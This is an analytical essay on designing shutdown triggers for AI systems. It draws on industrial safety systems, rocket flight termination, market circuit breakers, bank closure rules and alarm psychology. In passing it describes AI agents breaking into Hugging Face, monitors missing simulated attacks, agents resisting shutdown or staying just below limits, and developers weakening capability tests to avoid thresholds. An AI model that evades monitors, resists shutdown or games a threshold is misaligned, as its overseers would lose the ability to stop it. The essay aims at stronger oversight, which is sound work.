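Chemical plants and refineries separate protection from ordinary control in much the same way. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, a safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit that interprets their readings, and equipment, such as valves, that brings the process to a safe state. Engineers set a reliability target for each protective function based on the risk.

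Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and a mechanical relief valve fails to release it one time in 100. Without further protection, the tank would burst about once in 1,000 years. If the company will accept no more than one burst in 200,000 years, an automatic shutdown must fail no more than once in every 200 emergencies. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels, and this one falls in level 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

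The company then has to show that its equipment can meet the target. Suppose the shutoff valve sticks once in 100 years on average, and nobody notices until the next annual test. By then it will have been stuck for about six months on average, so it is out of action 0.5 per cent of the time. It would therefore fail in one of every 200 emergencies, which uses up the entire allowance and leaves none for failures of the sensors or the logic unit. Testing every six months would halve the valve's chance of failing in an emergency. A kill switch that nobody has tested since it was installed could likewise be broken without anyone knowing.

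Designers following IEC 61511 must also compare the system's response time with the process safety time, the interval between a fault and the dangerous event if nothing intervenes. The process safety time is close to the time to harm, and engineers can often calculate it from the volume of the tank and the rate at which pressure rises. Designers must also consider spurious trips, which can damage equipment as well as interrupt production. Restarting is dangerous too. In 2005 an explosion during the start-up of a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Unless the design specifies otherwise, a safety system under the standard therefore holds the process in its safe state until someone resets it, so the process can't restart just because the fault has disappeared from the readings.

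### Voting between detectors

A single sensor can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, so designers often fit several and combine their outputs by voting. Suppose three detectors err independently, each missing 1 per cent of emergencies and giving a false trip in 1 per cent of normal periods.

If any one detector can stop the process, the group misses an emergency only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 per cent. But the probability that at least one causes a false trip is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent.

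If two detectors must agree, at least two have to miss the emergency for the group to miss it. There are three possible pairs, and the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03 per cent.

The same calculation gives 0.03 per cent for false trips. A two-out-of-three vote therefore makes both errors more than thirty times rarer, whereas changing the threshold of a single detector makes one error rarer and the other more common.

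| Arrangement | Missed emergencies | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| One of two, taken twice | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Reactor designers use the last two arrangements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes "one out of two taken twice" for a set of four water-level switches. The switches form two pairs, and the reactor shuts down only if at least one switch in each pair detects low water. One faulty switch therefore can't cause an unnecessary shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

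Voting also lets technicians test the system while the plant is running. If a technician puts one of four channels into its tripped state for a test, a two-out-of-four vote becomes a one-out-of-three vote until the test is over. According to the NRC manual, a few sensors used at low power have only two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, so technicians have to bypass one before testing it. Protection then depends on the other channel alone.

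### When detectors share a fault

These figures depend heavily on the detectors failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a power surge or a calibration mistake. All three then miss the same 0.1 per cent of emergencies, whatever voting rule the designer chooses. The any-one-of-three arrangement misses 1,000 times as many emergencies as it would if failures were independent, and the two-of-three arrangement misses four times as many, or 0.12 per cent. Adding detectors with the same weakness can't bring either figure below 0.1 per cent, and if all their errors had a shared cause, three detectors would be no better than one.

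Using reactor records, Eide and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the probability that the automatic trip fails to a single cause disabling several components. They estimate that each of the two cards in the logic trains fails in 3.4 of every 10,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both cards would fail about once in nine million demands, but the researchers estimate that a shared failure occurs once in 100,000, nearly 90 times as often. That estimate depends partly on a statistical assumption drawn from other components, because they used no shared failures of these cards. The only one in the records happened during maintenance with the plant shut down.

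Software makes the problem worse, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. NRC's review of digital systems warns that a single bug could disable all the channels that run it, and nuclear guidelines often require either different software in each channel or an extensive analysis showing that one bug can't disable them all. In an older calculation in the same review, raising the assumed share of component failures with a common cause from 1 to 20 per cent increased the chance that the signal for emergency cooling would fail about 25-fold.

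The test of Anthropic's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks looks like a case of shared faults. The monitoring missed 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught 8 in every trial, so it missed at most 77 per cent of attempts overall. Even at that rate, only about three attacks would have escaped all ten times if the misses had been independent between trials. Ten copies of the monitor voting together would not have caught the other 17 or so. An outside party that wants a second detector should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic recorded by the cloud company, instead of running the developer's monitor again.

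### Range safety

Rocket launches are the closest engineering parallel to a third-party shutdown. At Cape Canaveral, an officer of the military range traditionally held the power to destroy a rocket. The officer did not work for the launch company and had no stake in whether its satellite reached orbit. The officer followed the rocket by radar and by the data it transmitted, while a computer continually predicted where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point crossed a line drawn before the launch to protect populated areas, the officer sent a coded radio command to equipment on the rocket, which cut off its engines or opened its fuel tanks with explosives.

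The officer could act but had little discretion, because the mission rules settled most questions in advance. Analysts calculated how soon a rocket could turn and endanger the public after tracking was lost. If tracking did not return within that time, the rules required the officer to assume that the rocket had become a danger. A similar rule for AI would stop a system when its monitor stopped reporting, after a delay based on how soon the system could cause harm.

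Rocket Lab, a launch company founded in New Zealand, lost its first Electron rocket on 25 May 2017, when safety officials lost reliable data on its position and terminated the flight. The rocket was about four minutes into its flight, at an altitude of 224 km. The company's investigation found nothing wrong with the rocket. A contractor had failed to turn on error correction in a piece of ground equipment, which corrupted the position data the officials received. Rocket Lab's own equipment showed the rocket on course throughout.

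Rocket Lab had an interest in showing that its rocket was not at fault, but the next Electron reached orbit in January 2018, which supports its account. The termination was a false alarm, yet the officials had no safe alternative if they couldn't tell where the rocket was. Their independence from the company did little to prevent the mistake because their data came through one incorrectly configured device. A second source of data might have saved the rocket, and even the company's own data could have served as one if the officials had decided beforehand how far to trust it.

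Launch companies have since moved the decision onto the rocket. In February 2017 SpaceX's Falcon 9 became the first American rocket to rely on an autonomous flight safety system for an operational launch, and Rocket Lab followed in December 2019. A dedicated computer, separate from the one used for steering, works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors. It checks the position against rules that safety authorities approved before the flight, and terminates the flight if the rocket breaks them. This removes the time an officer needs to decide and the radio link that delivers the order. An autonomous system would also have avoided the fault that ended Electron's first flight.

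The authorities still exercise their judgement before the launch, when they review the rules, the software and the tests. A government could regulate an automatic AI shutdown in the same way, with the developer running the equipment and an outside body approving the conditions for shutdown. That body would have to catch any mistakes before giving its approval, because nobody could correct them during the emergency.

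An automatic shutdown can take effect late even when it is triggered correctly, as happened in the first full flight test of SpaceX's Starship on 20 April 2023. The rocket lost several engines, then lost its steering and began to tumble. The onboard system issued the destruct command and the explosives fired, but SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said the rocket held together for about 40 seconds longer. It broke up over the Gulf of Mexico and injured nobody. SpaceX had to strengthen and requalify the destruct system before the next flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration listed further testing of it among 63 corrective actions.

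For launches where a failure could seriously endanger the public, US rules require a flight safety system with a design reliability of 99.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successful flight terminations. Because destroying that many rockets is impractical, engineers test the components and combine the results by analysis, which can miss a weakness that appears only in flight. A developer could stop a copy of an AI service 3,000 times at little cost. Those trials would need realistic conditions, including busy servers, agents spread across several data centres and agents that try to keep running, or they could miss weaknesses that appear only in real use.

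### Limits, physics and a safe stopped state

These industries can automate a shutdown because they can measure something close to the danger, they know enough physics to predict how a fault will develop, and the system is usually safer stopped than running. AI services meet each of these conditions only in part.

Pressure is a good basis for a trigger because excessive pressure itself breaks the pipe. A count of unfamiliar connections is only a sign that an agent may be doing something harmful, and harmless work can produce the same count. An attempt to use stolen credentials, or to enter a machine outside the scope of a test, is more directly linked to harm, so it makes a better trigger.

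The lack of known physics for AI behaviour is a larger gap. Engineers can calculate how fast a tank will fill or how far a rocket can turn, so they can set the limit early enough to leave time for the shutdown. There is no such calculation for how long an agent will take to copy itself, and the answer may change with the next model. An AI system might also alter its behaviour to stay just below the limit, which a pressure vessel doesn't do. A fixed limit for AI therefore needs frequent review, perhaps after every new version of the model.

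Stopping a process is not always safe, and IEC 61511 recognises that some processes have a safe state only under continuous control. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the chain reaction ends within seconds of a trip, but radioactive material in the fuel still produces heat, initially about 6 per cent of full power, so pumps must keep cooling it. INL's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) warns that losing external power can impair a plant's ability to reach and maintain a safe shutdown, and that at some plants such losses can account for most of the risk from internal events. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

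An AI model is in one respect easier to stop than a reactor, because its stored weights do nothing and need no cooling to stay harmless. But stopping the model in one place leaves any escaped copy running, so a shutdown makes the model safe only if the third party knows where all the copies are. A shutdown may also harm people who depend on the service, as it harmed security teams when Anthropic's models went offline in June.

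Shutting down an agent can also leave its work unfinished. If the power is cut while it is moving a hospital's records to a new database, the result may be two incomplete sets. Pausing after the current operation, or returning to the last complete version, would be safer than stopping immediately, provided the agent doesn't control when the pause begins. Where AI steers a vehicle or runs machinery, even choosing the safe state can be hard. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to move the car somewhere safer.

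How far an automatic shutdown can borrow from engineering therefore depends on what the AI is doing:

| Use of AI | Measurable limits | Predictable faults | Safe when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on isolated machines | Yes, such as contact with the outside | No | Usually |
| Public chat service | Few | No | Usually, if customers have a substitute |
| Agent that changes other people's systems | Some | No | Only if someone can finish or undo its work |
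| Control of vehicles or machinery | Yes, for the equipment | Partly, for the equipment | Only with a tested fallback |

Isolated research is the best candidate for an immediate automatic stop, because a false alarm wastes little more than computing time. OpenAI's agents also began the Hugging Face attack in that setting. Control of machinery is the worst candidate, even though its limits are the easiest to measure, because the machinery may have no safe stopped state. An airliner in flight has none, so designers fit duplicate flight controls that can keep it flying when one set fails. An operator that gives an AI system a comparable job should have a working substitute in place before the system starts, because an official can't create one in the minutes after an alarm.

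## Trading halts and bank closures

American stock exchanges have halted trading at published thresholds since 1988, and American regulators have had to act against failing banks on a fixed schedule since the early 1990s. Traders and bankers usually know these limits and change their behaviour because of them, so the record of these rules shows how a trigger performs when the people subject to it can anticipate it.

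### Why officials postpone a promised stop

An official can sincerely promise to stop a dangerous system and still find good reasons to wait when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, so the government says it will not build levees. But people build houses anyway because they expect the government to protect them once they exist, and the government then builds the levees.

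In a simplified version of their algebra, S is the benefit to society, x is what people do first, and π is the policy the government chooses afterwards. An official who decides after people have acted picks the policy at which a small change in π would bring no further gain:

∂S/∂π = 0.

A government that could bind itself beforehand would also count the effect of the expected policy on what people do:

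∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(∂x/∂π) = 0.

The added term is the value of deterrence. By the time the official decides, people have already built their houses, so she no longer takes deterrence into account.

Suppose an AI developer can spend $20m on safeguards before launching a model. Without them, the model will turn out to be dangerous a year later, when many businesses depend on it. Leaving it running would then cost an expected $400m, and shutting it down would cost $500m, of which the developer would bear $100m. An official deciding at that point should leave the model running, because that is cheaper. The developer expects this, so it doesn't buy the safeguards. If the law obliged the official to shut the model down, the developer would buy them to avoid losing $100m. Society would then pay $20m instead of $400m, and no shutdown would be necessary.

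Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred rules to discretion. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and hard to change except in emergencies. That exception is a problem for a shutdown trigger. Officials face the decision only in what may be an emergency, so letting them set the rule aside whenever the situation seems urgent would restore their discretion.

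The theory predicts delay only when the official cares about the disruption that stopping would cause. The Commerce Department took about a day to act against Anthropic's models in June 2026, and some officials may have welcomed the disruption. Bank regulators have more often erred by waiting, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation among the fields where the problem is especially notable.

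A company can plan around a fixed rule. Suppose a rule shuts down any agent that makes fifty connections to unapproved servers within ten minutes. A developer whose agent makes sixty can split the work between two agents that make thirty each, so neither reaches the limit even though the danger is the same.

### Market-wide halts in the United States

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent. The exchanges responded with "circuit breakers", rules that halt all trading after a steep fall. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day and do not apply after 3.25 p.m.

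The exchanges took more than twenty years to arrive at these figures. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces the changes. The first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which in 1988 meant 12 and 19 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but on 27 October that year a 350-point fall, only 4.54 per cent, stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

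The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10 per cent. This was too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes, so the exchanges lowered it to the present 7 per cent.

A fixed limit on an AI agent's connections would likewise become easier to reach if agents became busier. Setting the limit relative to recent activity would prevent that, but a developer or an agent could then raise the limit by gradually increasing the agent's activity.

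In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7 per cent threshold halted trading four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism itself worked each time, halting trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff stopped trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. The delay was short because the New York Stock Exchange had opened the call before the index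 reached the threshold. An AI regulator could likewise call the cloud company at the first warning, so that delivering the shutdown order would use much less of the time budget.

It is harder to tell whether the halts did any good. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm, since prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. But that might have happened without a halt, and the group consisted of the exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but so did trading volume, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares. The study finds that the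 halts helped on balance.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, however, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without the halts of March 2020. He saw no obvious signs that it was malfunctioning as prices neared the threshold. Investors had good reason to mark shares down in a pandemic. Circuit breakers are meant to guard against disorderly trading but respond only to the size of a fall, and Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorder.

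The four halts also show that a quiet record can be a poor basis for predicting how many halts will follow. From 1988 to the start of 2020, the market-wide breaker fired on only one day, and then a single shock set off all four. An agency watching many AI systems should expect similar clusters, for example when a developer updates a model that thousands of agents share.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Investors dislike being unable to sell while bad news arrives, so their reason to sell early grows as the halt gets nearer. This is called the magnet effect, and it means a trigger can contribute to the emergency it was designed to contain.

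The best-known example is from China in January 2016, where regulators had introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, prices fell 5 per cent soon after lunch, then reached 7 per cent only about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, prices reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

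*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth. Two days of trading can't establish how much of the fall the breaker caused, since the market was already weak. But the design gave traders a strong reason to sell quickly after the first halt, because a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day. In New York in 1997, the two thresholds were less than three percentage points apart, and many in the industry thought this had added to the selling after the first halt.

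*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study that supports the magnet effect. It compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, prices are generally lower, and they become much more volatile as they approach the threshold. The paper also examines trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to the nearest threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading increased. This matches the model, but volatility tends to rise in any steep fall, so the pattern alone does not prove that the breaker was responsible.

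*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports a larger figure for shares that were rising towards their daily price ceilings while the market as a whole collapsed. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt. The exact multiple is uncertain because the study covered only a small group of such shares.

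Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, reached the opposite conclusion about March 2020. Using detailed records of trades and quotes, they found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group made a simpler argument from the daily lows. The index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March and 12.18 per cent on 16 March, but recovered before reaching the next thresholds of 7 and 13 per cent respectively. A strong magnet effect should have pushed it to those thresholds. Both bodies have an interest in defending the breakers, and a handful of days is thin evidence, but a magnet effect should have been easiest to see on those days.

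These findings are compatible if the strength of the effect depends on the breaker's design. The Chinese breaker was tight for a market with large daily swings, and its second step ended trading for the day. The American one fires rarely, and its first step lasts 15 minutes. The evidence therefore supports wide gaps between steps and a mild first step. There is little evidence on how traders in the United States would behave as a day-long closure approached, because the S&P 500 has never come near the 20 per cent threshold under the current rules.

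### Halts in single shares

American exchanges also halt individual securities. They refuse trades outside a price band based on prices over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, they pause trading for five minutes. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were less frequent under this system than before exchanges had any such limits.

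The system performed badly on Monday 24 August 2015. Trading halted 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products (funds whose shares trade like a company's), an average of more than three each. Traders need the prices of the shares a fund owns to price the fund, and many of those shares had not yet started trading on their main exchange. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, adds that 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were recovering from their lows, so most of the halts interrupted a return to normal.

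The same morning, the market-wide breaker did not trigger. The SEC staff's analysis, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, attributes this to stale data. The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late, and until it did, the S&P 500 calculation used their closing prices from the previous Friday. The index showed a fall of 5.2 per cent at worst, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 per cent. With current prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7 per cent threshold for a halt. Prices recovered so quickly that the missed halt may have done no harm, but an AI monitor that shows the last known reading when its data stops arriving would have the same fault.

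The exchanges responded to the repeated halts by improving the condition for restarting trading. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth* (2017) describes a change that puts a security's listing exchange in charge of reopening it, so that one exchange can gather the waiting orders and find a workable price before trading restarts. Connected AI agents may need similar coordination when they restart, because an agent that resumes while the systems it depends on are still down could set off its alarm again.

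### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Circuit breakers protect the market from steep falls, but in 2012 they were little use against a single firm whose software had gone wrong. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Union's markets regulator, lists Knight Capital's out-of-control algorithms among the events that showed the importance of orderly trading. Knight was one of the largest share traders in the United States. The SEC's enforcement order of October 2013 explains what happened.

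A technician installing new software on Knight's eight order-routing servers missed one. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a since-abandoned function, and the missed server still had that function. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460m.

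Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

Its staff then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. A written instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have prevented most of the loss. The entire incident was shorter than the hour that OpenAI's current procedure allows between detection and a stop.

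After the loss, an industry group proposed that exchanges track each firm's exposure, warn the firm as it neared an agreed limit, and block its orders once it reached the limit. Exchanges began to offer such kill switches, and brokers added their own. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and exchanges to be able to cancel a firm's orders for it, including when a regulator suspends the firm.

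This arrangement would suit AI agents well. The customer or developer, who knows what normal use looks like, would set the limit in advance, and a third party such as the cloud company would enforce it without having to judge what the agent is doing. Someone would still have to check that the limit is low enough to be effective. Such a switch also stops new orders without undoing old ones. Knight still had to unwind the roughly $6.65bn of unwanted positions it held at the end of the morning.

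### Closing banks on a schedule

In the 1980s, American regulators allowed hundreds of insolvent savings institutions to stay open. Closing them would have meant admitting a large loss immediately, while waiting offered some hope of recovery. The owners of an insolvent institution had little left to lose, and many made risky loans that would rescue the institution if repaid and leave the deposit insurer with the loss if not. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124bn.

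Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a tiered trigger meant to keep regulators from choosing to wait. The trigger depends on a bank's capital, the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Regulators calculate several capital ratios, and the worst one determines the bank's tier. The simplest, the leverage ratio, is core capital divided by total assets.

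| Tier | Leverage ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; may not pay dividends; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulator must also impose at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
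| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Regulator must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

The conditions are fixed, but officials carry out the measures and keep some discretion. In the fourth tier, for example, they must act but may choose how. In the last tier, a regulator can take another course if it documents why that would better protect the insurance fund and gets the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund.

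The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the system in 2011, after more than 300 banks had failed since 2007 at a cost to the fund of almost $60bn. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of falling capital and then failed had caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, those losses were similar to the losses from failed banks that had never gone through it, so the process had not made failure cheaper. This comparison somewhat understates the system's benefit because it leaves out banks that raised capital to avoid the lower tiers and survived.

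GAO explained that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's capital falls only when it records a loss, which can be long after its borrowers get into trouble. This adds to the detection delay, and a deadline that starts when capital crosses the threshold can't recover that time. Supervisors had often noticed the trouble well before it showed in the ratios, but how soon they acted varied widely. GAO recommended that regulators consider further triggers, and found that measures such as earnings, loan quality and reliance on unstable funding helped to predict failure.

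A bank can also manage its ratio of capital to assets. Suppose it has assets of $100bn and capital of $4.5bn, and its managers suspect that $1bn of loans will never be repaid. If they record the loss, capital falls to $3.5bn, the ratio falls to 3.5 per cent, and the bank is undercapitalised. If they wait another quarter to record it, the ratio stays at 4.5 per cent. Or they can record the loss, sell $12bn of safe bonds and use the money to repay debts. The bank then has $3.5bn of capital and $87bn of assets, which puts its ratio back above 4 per cent. But it has no more capital than before, and its assets are riskier on average. Regulators partly prevent such sales from hiding a bank's weakness by also using ratios that count risky assets more heavily. They have more difficulty preventing managers from delaying losses, because the managers know the borrowers best.

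### Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8bn selling bonds. The next day its customers withdrew $42bn, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100bn on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

Prompt corrective action had played no part, because the bank was in the top tier. By the end of 2022, rising interest rates had cut about $15bn from the market value of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity of about $16bn. The rules let banks leave such losses out of their capital ratios unless they sold the bonds, so no threshold on those ratios would have revealed the problem. The rules also allowed 90 days for closing a critically undercapitalised bank, which was far too slow for a run that took two days.

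Discretionary supervision did little better. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that its supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. In August 2022 they began work on a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement measure, but had not issued it when the bank failed seven months later. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. This is a more ordinary cause of delay than the one Kydland and Prescott described. The supervisors were still collecting evidence for a milder step and had not yet considered closing the bank.

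The customers' behaviour resembled the magnet effect. More than nine-tenths of the deposits were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit, so a closure could have trapped the money, and each depositor had reason to leave before the others did. On the Sunday, the government guaranteed every deposit in full, which gives large depositors at other banks less reason to examine their own bank.

### Lessons for AI developers

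An AI developer subject to a fixed threshold could influence the measurement, much as a bank can because it values its own loans. Exchanges can publish exact thresholds with little risk of manipulation because no single trader controls the S&P 500. An AI developer, however, decides which version of a model to test, which tools to give it and how hard to try to elicit its capabilities, and it often decides whether an alert was only part of an exercise. If it expected a model to cross a capability threshold, it could give the model fewer tools in the test, or schedule the test for after the launch, without falsifying any results.

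Prompt corrective action suggests a partial defence, using several measures that are hard to improve at the same time. A better defence is for someone other than the developer to do the measuring. Outside testers could choose when and how to test, and a cloud company could supply its own traffic records. Requirements to report incidents help less when the developer also decides what counts as an incident.

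Finance also offers reasons for and against publishing a threshold. Publication lets outsiders see when an official has failed to act, which was Kydland and Prescott's reason for simple rules. But it also shows a developer how far its system can go without triggering a shutdown. A regulator could publish the kind of harm that requires a shutdown and the deadline for an official's decision, while keeping the monitor's exact settings confidential except to an auditor.

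A deadline for decisions would also work well for AI systems. Requiring an official to choose a measure from a list by a deadline limits delay without dictating the response to facts nobody foresaw. But the deadline has to match how quickly harm could occur. Ninety days would be reasonable for a model that has worrying test results but is still locked inside the developer's laboratory. It would be too long for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, which needed less than 13 hours.

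The magnet effect applies less clearly to AI systems. Suspending an AI service does not trap its customers' money, so they have less reason to panic than traders or depositors. They might still hurry to finish jobs before an expected stop, and a developer might bring a launch forward for the same reason. More seriously, an agent might speed up an escape because it has found out how close it is to the shutdown limit. The incidents of 2026 provide no evidence of this, but the possibility is a reason for the first automatic step to block escape, such as by cutting outside connections.

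A timer, which is how trading restarts after a halt, is a poor restart condition for AI. A fifteen-minute halt can help a market because traders use the time to gather information and reconsider their orders. But a paused agent will repeat the behavior that led to the pause when it resumes, unless someone has found and removed the cause.

AI regulators also lack anything like the FDIC. When a bank closes on a Friday, the FDIC usually gives customers access to their insured deposits by Monday, often through another bank that has agreed to take over. This makes closure much less costly, so the threat of closure is more credible. In the earlier example, the official left a dangerous model running because shutting it down would have cost $500m and leaving it on $400m. If customers had a tested substitute that cut the cost of a shutdown to $300m, she would shut the model down even without a rule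 requiring it. The developer would expect this and buy the safeguards.

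## Experiments on people who must decide to stop a system

An official forced to decide by a deadline may still decide badly. She may have learned to distrust her alarms or stopped paying attention on a quiet night, or the developer may talk her out of a stop. Psychologists have studied all of these problems, mostly with students, drivers and clinicians, and in 2026 several teams published experiments on people who supervise AI agents. None of the experiments described here involved an official with the power to shut down an AI service.

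### Alarms that are often false

Designers of safety alarms usually prefer a false alarm to a missed emergency. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation sounds the alarm, so most alarms are false. People who have heard many false alarms respond to later ones more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

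In the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues had students work on a task while alarms of varying reliability sounded. About nine in ten students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms proved true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about a quarter of all the alarms.

Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is a poor way to decide on a shutdown. If the official can't tell one alarm from another, she should act on all of them when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds her threshold, and otherwise on none. In the earlier example, shutting the system down at every alarm cost $6.0bn and ignoring them all cost $10bn. An official who shut it down at a random 8.7 per cent of alarms, the share that were real, would expect to lose almost $9.7bn, nearly as much as with no monitor.

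People do better when they can check an alarm against other evidence. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while also pressing a key whenever a gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and these failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

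When a real failure set off the alarm, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds, and those with the false-alarm-prone one took 1.69 seconds. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds, so an alarm with many false alarms was worse than none. The false-alarm-prone alarm also worsened students' work with the joystick, even while it was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had reported a similar shift of attention after tracking pilots' eyes. Missed failures did less damage to trust. Students whose alarm missed most failures still responded within 0.37 seconds when it did sound.

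The same experiment provides some of the better evidence for human judgement. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms acted on 93 per cent of the true alarms and overrode 65 per cent of the false ones. If the official did as well with her monitor, her expected loss over the same 1,000 days would fall to about $3.4bn, little more than half the cost of shutting down at every alarm. She would lose that advantage only if she acted on fewer than about 64 per cent of the true alarms.

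The official might well do worse than the students. Fewer than half of their alarms were false, compared with 91 per cent of hers, and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect. The students could also read the gauge themselves, while an official who sees only the developer's alert has nothing to check it against and may fall back on probability matching, which means responding to alarms about as often as they prove true.

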